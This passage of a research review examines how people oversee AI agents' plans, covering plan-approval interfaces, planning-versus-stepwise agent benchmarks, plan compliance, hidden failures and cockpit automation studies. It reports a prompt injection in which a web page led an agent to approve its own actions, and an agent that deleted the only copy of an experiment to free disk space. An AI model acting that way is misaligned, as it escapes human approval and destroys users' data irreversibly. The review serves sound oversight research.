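| With a simulated user running a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user holding notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent asked for little help, but the simulated user also commented on the plan before work began and gave the final answer whenever the agent had none. The user with notes gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. No run tested joint planning by itself, so its share of the gain is unknown. The agent was also weak. By July 2025 the best autonomous systems were already scoring about 80% on GAIA's separate test questions, so a helper could add less to them.

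The plans in these tests were also short, with a median of two steps on GAIA and on two other benchmarks. *Magentic-UI* warns that editing may become too laborious as plans grow. A user who can quickly correct a two-step plan may do less well with the 20 steps of the database move.

Twelve people then used the system for an hour, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the plan beforehand to add personal preferences. Most also tried to change it during the run, with mixed success, and one complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Several wanted to go back to a finished step, correct it and rerun the task from there, which the system didn't allow.

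Participants also disagreed about approvals. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while others wanted more approvals than were strictly needed. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan again after asking for a change to it. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, but decided to trust it anyway. People may not correct an error even when the agent stops to give them the chance.

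The system must also prevent the agent from giving itself approval. None of 24 attacks on Magentic-UI succeeded with the normal protections on. After the developers switched the protections off, instructions planted in a web page could get the agent to log into its own control interface and approve its own actions.

### Plans in cells

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa for researchers, mainly for work with scientific papers. It lets people go back to a finished step. It borrows from computational notebooks, documents in which programmers run code one block at a time and see each result underneath.

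A researcher highlights a question in a document, and the agent proposes a plan as a list of editable steps. Each step belongs to either the agent or the researcher. The researcher can run one step at a time or all of them, in which case the agent works until it reaches a step that belongs to the researcher. When a search step returns a list of papers, the researcher can remove some and add others before the next step uses the list. If a change to one step makes later steps incoherent, the system replaces them, even after work has begun.

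Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both with the same underlying agent, to work on unfinished questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it lower than the chat. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful their output was. With Cocoa, people spent 15.2% of the session working on the agent's results, for example by correcting a list, compared with 3.1% in the chat. They spent 33.6% of the session just reading output, compared with 54.1% in the chat.

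The researchers had more control, but there is no sign that their work was better. The chat lacked the visible plan, the editable results and the division of steps, so it's also unclear which of these gave them more control. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing an editable plan that can't run one step at a time.

Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. In the laboratory, most had handed every step to the agent, even those Cocoa had assigned to them. Some were curious to see what the agent would do, and one said there was no time for anything else. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, experiments and close reading. One participant often kept the last step because it held the project's main new idea, and didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Short studies may therefore exaggerate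 how much people want to delegate.

When brainstorming, a few participants preferred to get one step at a time because they couldn't know the next step before seeing the last result. For literature reviews, which are more predictable, participants liked having the full plan. Feng and colleagues conclude that designers should fit the length of the plan to the task. That is plausible, but it rests on a few people's remarks rather than a comparison of plan lengths.

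### Editing a plan as a graph

AMBIPOM, described in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), displays the plan as an editable graph rather than a list, with a box for each subtask and arrows showing which results feed into which. Users can rewrite, merge or split boxes, and can ask a language model to revise all or part of the plan. They can run a single subtask and read its output, or run the whole plan.

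The study by He and colleagues made a closer comparison than Cocoa's. Thirteen people from an industry laboratory corrected faulty plans with the full system and with a version that looked similar but lacked the more advanced edits. The researchers expected the advanced edits to produce better plans, but participants made slightly better plans with the basic ones, although merging and splitting took less mental effort with the advanced tools. The result is a little easier to believe because it went against the researchers' expectations, though 13 colleagues are still a small and friendly sample.

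Ten of the 13 participants inspected and repaired the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. As participants gained experience, they trusted the system's editing help more, but they went from examining intermediate results carefully to accepting answers that looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this decline in checking to fatigue. The sessions, which covered both versions, lasted between 70 and 171 minutes.

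A separate test without human participants shows a danger in correcting only one part of a plan. He and colleagues damaged working plans for solving maths problems, then asked a language model to repair them. When it rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the repaired plans gave the right answer. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, 54.5% did, and showing it the rest of the plan raised this to 65.7%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because only the instructions for whole-plan repairs identified the boxes by name. Still, repairing one part left the other boxes unchanged, and the plan often still failed. An administrator who asks an AI to revise step 9 of the database move should therefore have it check the other 19 steps too.

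### Where the person can step in

| System | Before the work starts | Once it has started |
|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN | Move activities, add some or all of the requests, discuss the plan at a meeting | Change the next day's plan |
| Magentic-UI | Edit the steps and accept the plan | Pause, take over the browser, approve new plans and risky actions |
| Cocoa | Edit steps and decide who does each one | Correct a result, change the remaining steps, run a step again |
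| AMBIPOM | Edit the graph, or have a model revise all or part of it | Run one subtask at a time, inspect its output, revise the plan |

In the database move, Magentic-UI would probably pause for the administrator's approval before the deletion at step 15, but nothing in particular would make it pause after step 8, where the delivery notes are garbled. In a system like Cocoa, she could assign the comparison at step 10 to herself and read some customer records instead of counting them. If she saw the damage, she could correct the copying step and run it again before any application switched over.

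That depends on her choosing the right step to keep, thinking to look at the notes, and still being able to correct the error. Cocoa's users were mostly searching for and summarising papers, and AMBIPOM's were answering questions, so rerunning a faulty step took time but did no harm. Neither study included a step like the deletion, which going back to an earlier cell would not undo.

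## Tests of AI agents that plan everything first or one step at a time

In the systems described so far, a person could repair a weak plan. Researchers have also tested whether agents working alone perform better or worse when they plan further ahead. In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a design in which a language model reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and chooses the next action. Designs such as ReWOO, in which the model writes all the steps before acting, followed in 2023.

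### Looking things up

The most direct comparison is by Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* They gave both kinds of agent the same models, tools and examples, and nearly the same instructions. In their notation, q is the question, a is an action, o is what a tool returns, and π is the language model that chooses. An agent working one step at a time chooses each action from the question and everything that has happened so far:

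aₜ = π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

An agent with a complete plan chooses all n actions from the question alone:

(a₁, …, aₙ) = π(q)

It then runs them without consulting the model again unless a tool fails, for example by returning nothing. After a failure at step k, it replans the remaining steps:

new plan = π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

Otani and colleagues suspected that complete plans had looked fragile in earlier studies because the agents had no way to replan. When an agent replans after a failure, the model has as much information as it would have had working one step at a time. A step-by-step agent checks results after every action, while an agent that starts with a complete plan checks them only after a failure.

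The tests used about 3,000 questions from five datasets. KQA Pro, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ require lookups in structured databases of facts. The fifth dataset, based on HotpotQA, requires searches of Wikipedia and sometimes combines several questions in one task. One question is whether Instagram's parent company has more employees than Google. To answer it, the agent has to identify the parent company, look up how many employees each company has and compare the two numbers.

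Four models attempted every question three times with each design. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the two designs scored within four percentage points of each other. Complete plans usually needed a third to half as many input tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. The table gives one example from each dataset, including the largest differences in both directions.

| Dataset and model | Correct with a complete plan | Correct one step at a time | Input tokens, one step at a time ÷ complete plan |
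|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6 |
| WebQSP, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1% | 72.9% | 3.2 |
| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 3.6 |
| GraphQ, Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 3.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4 |

The saving is in input, because a step-by-step agent rereads its instructions and tool descriptions before every action. It was largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools, and smallest on some of the other datasets, at 1.3 times. With complete plans, only GPT-5-mini produced less output, and the other three models produced more.

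Gemini-3-Flash did worse one step at a time largely because it got stuck repeating itself. On GrailQA it repeated an identical tool call in 29.3% of tasks, compared with 1.9% when it had a complete plan. In one HotpotQA run it searched for a film director's occupations, got nothing, and sent the same search again. With a complete plan, it had to rewrite all the remaining steps after each failure, and it reworded the search and moved on to another part of the question. Otani and colleagues think that having to plan all the remaining steps makes a model reconsider its strategy. But GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 rarely repeated themselves with either design, so the problem seems to be specific to certain models.

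On HotpotQA, by contrast, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini both did significantly better one step at a time. Searches of ordinary text return less predictable results than database queries, which could make it more useful to read each result before writing the next query. But the other two models did slightly worse step by step on the same questions.

Otani and colleagues also made the tools less forgiving, by requiring exact database terms or returning only the top search result. This didn't consistently favor the step-by-step agents, as it should have if reading every result makes an agent more robust. They coped better in some cases, such as GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA, but Gemini-3-Flash lost 19 points on the same benchmark working one step at a time and 6.5 with complete plans. Neither design used the models' built-in interfaces for calling tools, because those can't express a complete plan. Step-by-step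 agents normally use them, so the test may have understated how well they do.

The more important limit is that these tools only look things up. A bad query wastes tokens but can't do anything irreversible, and the agent then tries another. An agent also can't replan after a failure unless it learns of the failure, and in the database move nothing alerts it to the garbled delivery notes.

### Acting on a simulated world

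Acting for long stretches without checking results does more harm when the actions change something. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated households and science experiments. The agents either chose one action at a time or wrote up to five at once. In a third version, the model also predicted the result of each action, except those that only gathered information. If a result didn't match the prediction, the software discarded the rest of the batch and the model replanned.

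| Simulation | One action at a time | Up to five, unchecked | Up to five, checked against expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks, in text) | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments, in text) | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks, in images) | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 |

Running actions in unchecked batches lowered scores by 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Checking recovered nearly all of that loss and still cost about 30% less than running one action at a time. In one unchecked run, the agent tried to put a glass cup into a closed oven. The simulator rejected the action, but the agent switched the oven on anyway because that was the next action in its batch.

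Zhu and colleagues also tried replanning only when the simulator reported a failure, the rule that had worked for lookups. With one model in each of the two text simulations, this rule scored 3.7 and 5.2 points lower than checking results against expectations. The simulator may report no failure even when an action hasn't done what the rest of the plan needs. Checking against expectations can still miss a problem if the expectation is poorly chosen. For example, a model that expected matching record counts at step 10 would find them, so the check would pass. The check also happens after the action, too late to prevent an irreversible step.

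In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whole plans with three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Agents with a complete plan that they never revised solved more tasks than ReAct agents with no plan in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Agents that revised their plan after each step did better than those that never revised it, also in 7 of the 12.

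Whether revising the plan helped depended partly on the task. In the household simulation, where an agent may have to search for an object, revising the plan raised all three models' scores by 4 to 11 points. On the software bugs, two of the three models scored higher with the unrevised plan, by 6 and 8 points.

"Search" was often the most successful approach. In search, an agent writes several complete plans, carries out each one separately and keeps the best result. It does better partly because it gets several attempts. An administrator couldn't use it for the database move, because there is only one old copy to delete.

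Oota and colleagues also let each model choose how to plan for each task. In 11 of the 12 combinations, letting the model choose did worse than using the best single approach for every task. An AI advisor that decides when to plan ahead may therefore do worse than one that always uses the approach its developers chose after testing the options.

The choice of model may matter more than how the agent plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared agents' plans with the strict definitions used in automated planning and found that success varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs. The agents also rarely recognised that a goal was unachievable, so a complete plan is weak evidence that the task can be done.

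### Whether agents follow their plans

Approving a plan gives the administrator control only if the agent follows it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined whether agents do so in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. Its standard instructions contain a four-part plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. The researchers ran SWE-agent with the standard plan, with no plan and with six variations, using four models.

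Their compliance score combines three fractions: how many of the planned phases the agent carried out, how many came in the right order, and how well it avoided adding unplanned phases. The score is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the fix without running either test gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing, which gives about 0.63.

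Compliance with the plan varied widely between models. Devstral-small followed nearly every phase in order but added work that wasn't in the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, which seems sensible. The two DeepSeek models often skipped phases. For two of the four models, compliance was significantly higher in successful runs, though this could be partly because easier bugs let an agent finish the plan.

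Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, and Liu and colleagues concluded that a plan with a missing phase was worse than none. The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. When they removed the reproduction test from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 sent badly formatted tool calls in 349 of 497 tasks, which has little to do with the plan's quality. Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average, although that comparison covered only 31 bugs.

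In that study, the developers supplied the plan. An administrator approving the database move would read a plan the agent wrote itself, which is closer to what Oota and colleagues tested. In one of their conditions, the model wrote a plan and then worked as an ordinary ReAct agent with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the plan's order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3.6-35B, did so.

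| Benchmark | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 62% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| WebArena | 66% | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |

By this measure, hardly any plan as long as the database move would be followed in full. The measure is strict, however, because a single skipped step counts as a failure. An agent with an independent 80% chance of following each step would follow 51% of three-step plans in full but only 11% of ten-step plans, even though it is equally reliable at every step. It's also often unclear whether an action carries out a planned step. The program's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of two human annotators, who agreed with each other about as much.

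Software can enforce a plan by giving the model one step at a time. In 9 of the 12 combinations that Oota and colleagues tested, enforced complete plans solved more tasks than plans left to the model, and in 2 they solved fewer. The comparison is imperfect because, without enforcement, the model could choose other kinds of plan. Enforcement fixes the order of the steps but doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them. On ALFWorld, agents completed every step of an enforced plan before reaching their action limit in only 54% to 73% of tasks.

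A model may lose track of a plan even when it can still read it. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed the same actions and results to a model with and without the exchange in which it had made its plan, and compared the model's internal states. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference at the second action was about a quarter as large as at the first. This fits with the benefit of reminding a model of its plan. But the first action may already carry out part of the plan, so a smaller difference doesn't prove that the model has dropped it.

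Agents can follow a plan much more closely when making their next choice. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) used tasks in which an agent could usefully read either of two records first, and gave it a plan that put record A first, a plan that put record B first, or no plan. In simulated retail customer service, one model read A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 0.3% with the B-first plan, and 84.9% with no plan.

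Switching the plan changed the agent's choice by about 91 points, while removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6. A researcher who tested only the removal might have concluded that the agent barely used plans. The choice without a plan also depended on incidental details of presentation. In a second test, reversing the order of a customer's list of records changed how often that model read A first from 96.7% to zero.

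An agent that follows a plan may therefore only be doing what it would have done anyway. To test whether a person can redirect an agent by changing its plan, an evaluator should make an edit that goes against the agent's habits. An agent that follows its plan may still fail, though. In 1,080 complete tasks, Li and colleagues found that supplying a plan changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 points, and every difference in the customer-service tasks could have been due to chance.

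A reviewer may also be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one by reading it. When a language model rated the ALFWorld plans in Oota and colleagues' study, its ratings barely correlated with task success (0.18 at most). People might judge better, but *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. After agents explored a website and revised their plans, they completed more of their subgoals, but the new plans looked less like plans written by people. A reviewer who chose the plan that looked more like a person's would have chosen the less effective one.

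Finally, an agent can follow the form of a plan while working towards the wrong goal. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a controller that asks 40 households to cut their electricity use when the local grid is overloaded. They changed the controller's objective but not its declared planning method. An automatic check still showed complete agreement with the declared method, even though the voltage shortfall grew by a factor of 2.68. An administrator needs to check what the steps achieve as well as whether they match the plan.

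### Long tasks with lasting effects

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. People marked the first mistake in each run. The study didn't compare planning horizons, but it shows what happens after a mistake when an agent reads the result of every action.

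After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Mistakes also clustered. In software repair, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The simple model of review intervals doesn't fit runs with clustered mistakes.

Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on what they could see. Software agents overlooked most of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one, because failing tests exposed the errors and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Agents in the terminal usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved only 19% of such tasks. The benefit of choosing one step at a time therefore depends on how much the result of each step reveals, as the users of Suchman's photocopier also found.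 In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, so an agent that replanned only after a reported failure would often have done so too late or not at all.

Some of these failures start early enough for a complete plan to reveal them. In 46% of the failed runs, the first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which used AI tools to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, also found that faults arose early. In most of those runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the work, but no agent used it. In *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, 47.7% of harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task. A person who knew what they wanted might notice a misunderstanding in a plan before the agent acted.

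Other harmful actions wouldn't be in the plan. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task and 75% irreversible. In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. The disk space problem came up during the work, so a person who approved a plan at the start would not have seen the deletion in it.

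Software that pauses before such actions has to recognise them, and a search for suspicious commands missed 77% of them. Another language model can review the work, but when six leading models looked for the first mistake in complete runs of software or terminal work, even the best found it in fewer than a third of the runs. Scout, a much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task, did better.

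Developers can also make more actions reversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that lets agents recover from errors such as deleting an important file or corrupting a database, and reports that it improves their results on long tasks. The agent still has to notice the error while recovery is possible.

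## Flight-planning experiments with pilots and dispatchers

Most tests of agents leave out the person who has to judge the plan, but experiments with airline pilots study that person. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots to reroute flights around storms and varied when a computer offered a complete plan.

The experiment compares people who build a plan themselves with people who get one from a computer, either on request or before they have started thinking about the problem. It doesn't test step-by-step guidance, because every pilot chose a complete route and none of them flew it.

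### Three versions of a flight planner

The program displayed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its planned route, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Pilots could compare up to four routes, and for each one the program worked out the altitudes, arrival time and remaining fuel. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigational point after another.
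- **Constraints:** the pilot could also set the destination and the most turbulence and rain he would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic:** the program also proposed a route at the start, avoiding all the turbulence and rain in the forecast.

Pilots using the constraints and automatic versions could still sketch their own routes. All the pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. They had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines, and their experience had no apparent relationship to how well they did.

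In Case 1, a storm blocked the way from Portland towards Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in both the constraints group and the automatic group took the program's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten in the sketching group chose that route, and six stayed further north.

Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each version made pilots look at. At one point on the northern route, a pilot could turn towards Chicago or stay north a little longer. Pilots sketching their own route had to choose the next point before continuing, so they zoomed in and saw how close the earlier turn came to the forecast storm. That led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots given a ready-made route looked at it on the national map, saw that it avoided the storm and saved fuel, and accepted it.

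Something similar could happen in the database move. If the administrator writes the copying command for step 8 herself, she may have to choose a character encoding, which could make her think about accented letters. She doesn't have to make that choice when she just reads "copy the customer table" in a list of 20 steps.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because it doesn't identify what the pilots failed to look at or why. Their own explanation is more useful, but they developed it after seeing the results. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't realised this would matter in Case 1. They admit they overlooked the uncertainty themselves, much like the pilots who received a route.

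All the northern routes in Case 1 were reasonable, so the closer look made little difference to safety. Sketching also had disadvantages. Two sketchers left the original route too late, which used more fuel. In Case 2, between Oakland and Joliet in Illinois, pilots could go north or south of a line of storms. Four of the ten sketchers went south, into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer than the northern route. Three sketchers never opened the wind display. Only three pilots in the constraints group opened it, but nine of the ten went north, as the program suggested.

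### When the computer's route was poor

In Case 3, the researchers chose weather that would make the program's first proposal a poor one. Storms covered much of the way from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and some were too tall to fly over. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. A western route was better. One of the ten sketchers, three pilots in the constraints group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route.

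Few pilots in the automatic group accepted the program's proposal without looking at anything else, and nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction. Several produced a western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They then accepted the program's eastern route by default, without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. At least one said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

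The pilots looked for a reason to reject the western route and found one, but they didn't examine the proposed eastern route as closely.

Layton and colleagues also counted how many pilots in each group of ten worked out routes in more than one direction:

| Flight | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

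The automatic group compared fewer directions than the sketchers in the first two cases but more in the last two. The count may overstate how much the automatic group explored, since that group started with one direction already worked out. But that was true in all four cases, so it can't explain the change. People given a ready-made plan sometimes still look at alternatives, though they can end up with a bad plan even then.

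Drawing the route by hand didn't guarantee a good one either. The sketcher who took the eastern route in Case 3 chose it one point at a time. From Pueblo he headed for Amarillo because it was further from a storm than the other option, and at Amarillo he again compared only the next points. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole, and in the debriefing he said the western one was clearly better. Another sketcher's route went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route.

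The groups are too small to show that the automatic version led more pilots to the bad route. If the version made no difference, a gap at least as wide as four pilots against one would still occur about 30% of the time. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe one design as causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The gap of nine against two in Case 1 is very unlikely to be chance, but the program's route in that case was acceptable.

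Case 4 had no clearly correct answer. Flying north of a single storm near Dallas saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly north-east. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the northern route the program proposed, compared with five in each of the other groups. A third of all pilots went south, accepting the delay to stay clear of the storm. If a program proposes only one route, a pilot may not realise he has this choice.

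Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should propose the best route in each direction, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. They also suggest alerting pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm, but they didn't test either idea.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997) drew on both experiments in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and found that a computer's suggestion early in a person's thinking can affect how that person assesses the situation and lead to a poor decision.

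"Brittleness" here means that a program can fail in situations its designers didn't anticipate. A common safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but that works less well if the program's suggestion has already affected the person's judgement. The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots. But the dispatchers used the same software, so their results show little about how people respond to other kinds of bad plan.

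### Help before the recommendation

A recommendation might do less harm if the person has already thought about the problem by the time it arrives. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose an alternative airport when something went wrong during a flight. All of them had a table of nearby airports with details such as weather, runways and remaining fuel, but the help differed between four groups of eight:

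- One group had only the plain table, and only once the problem had occurred.
- Another group also received up to three recommended airports at that point.
- A group with "continuous support" had the table throughout the flight. Yellow and red highlights marked possible difficulties, but the program recommended nothing.
- The last group had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations when the problem occurred.

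Comparing airport recommendations with continuous support is relevant here because a recommendation gives the pilot a finished answer, while continuous support helps with the pilot's own reasoning. They don't exactly match complete plans and step-by-step guidance, since an airport is a single choice rather than a 20-step plan, and continuous support provides information rather than steps.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the program recommended Hanover without accounting for the other aircraft bound for Hamburg. In the real event that inspired the scenario, those aircraft had filled Hanover. One of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six of the eight with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with both.

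Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of help with the plain table, and only the increase with recommendations alone was statistically significant. The difference between recommendations (six) and continuous support (four) could easily be due to chance. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, a position paper that reviews their own research, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) write that continuous support led to less overreliance. The difference was in that direction, but the evidence is weaker than their wording suggests.

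The highlights could also mislead pilots. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet, so the program marked it in red. Pilots who saw the plain table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Many pilots who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they thought the runway was fine.

Recommendations alone didn't lead to faster decisions than continuous support. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca for an urgent emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots with only the recommendation were less prepared, so they had to check it before deciding.

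This preparation was less useful when something interrupted it. In the third scenario an engine failed, and pilots spent several minutes dealing with it before choosing an airport. By then the aircraft had moved, so they had to reconsider their options.

The heart attack scenario also shows why such experiments need a group without AI help. The researchers expected pilots to dislike Casablanca, because four pilots they had consulted wanted to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 participants chose it, including seven of the eight who had the plain table and no AI help. Without that group, the researchers could easily have mistaken the other participants' agreement with the program for overreliance.

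Afterwards, 17 pilots said they found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some suggested that the program show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided. One compared this to a captain who withholds his opinion until the first officer has spoken, because a first officer who hears it first will probably just agree.

Telling people to check each recommendation may not be enough. Zhang and Reicherts report that pilots in an earlier study said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but also rejected the idea of reviewing everything it recommended.

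### Waiting for consent, or acting unless stopped

Those programs only advised. When automation carries out actions itself, researchers distinguish two arrangements. In management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for permission, as in plan approval and step approval. In management by exception, it acts unless someone stops it.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at noticing when the automation carried out an instruction inappropriately, and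 missed this most often when it did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a habit that helps explain this. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check that the automation has done what they expected, instead of scanning all the instruments. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot enters a new runway. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if the new runway is parallel to the old one. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't look for it.

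In the database move, the administrator might approve step 12, in which the AI points the applications at the new server, and then check that the applications are using it. That check wouldn't reveal whether the AI had also turned off the software that copies new orders back to the old server.

Automation can also make it harder to recognise a bad instruction. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, a system automatically loaded instructions from air traffic control into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about what the aircraft was doing and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot.

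Management by exception has a different weakness. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would largely choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked through simulated incidents. Controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, because there was little evidence of trouble and stepping in would add to their workload and could disrupt traffic. If they waited, they had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse.

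An automatic alarm doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to decide when it should sound. Dekker and Woods found that designers typically set the threshold too early or too late. They also argue that the supervisor has to judge whether whoever is in charge is dealing with an unusual event, because the event isn't by itself a reason to intervene. In steel plants in the 1970s, supervisors of newly automated equipment often let faults get worse because they didn't know whether stepping in would interfere with the automation's own corrections.

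Olson and Sarter studied consent, and Dekker and Woods studied exceptions, so the two experiments don't show which arrangement catches more errors. Consent is safer when nobody is paying attention. If an AI announces that it will delete the old database in ten minutes unless the administrator objects, and she is in a meeting, the data is lost, whereas waiting for her permission only delays the move. But if she is at her desk and doesn't know about the damaged delivery notes, she may allow the deletion under either arrangement.

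### From cockpits to language models

Pilots and dispatchers have years of training, while most people who ask a language model for a plan lack comparable training in its subject. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gives some idea of how much this matters by comparing tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI offered a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who saw no suggestions were wrong less often on the same questions.

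Expertise therefore reduced overreliance but didn't prevent it. When the AI explained itself only with written reasons, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Since language models usually give written reasons, expertise in the subject may protect people less than the flight experiments suggest. But a tutoring decision is very different from a flight plan, so the percentages don't carry over.

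People with less expertise could also benefit less from building a plan themselves. A pilot who zooms in on the edge of a storm knows that storms don't always follow the forecast, but someone moving a database for the first time may choose a character encoding without knowing why it matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that less expert users may need more direction from the AI, such as explanations that point them to the important information.

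Language models also differ from the flight planner in the 1994 experiment. The planner had a known weakness, which was that it relied on forecasts, and it drew each route on a map that could also show the weather. A language model can be wrong in many more ways, and people may trust its plan because it sounds plausible. But it can also comment on a plan that a user has written in ordinary sentences.

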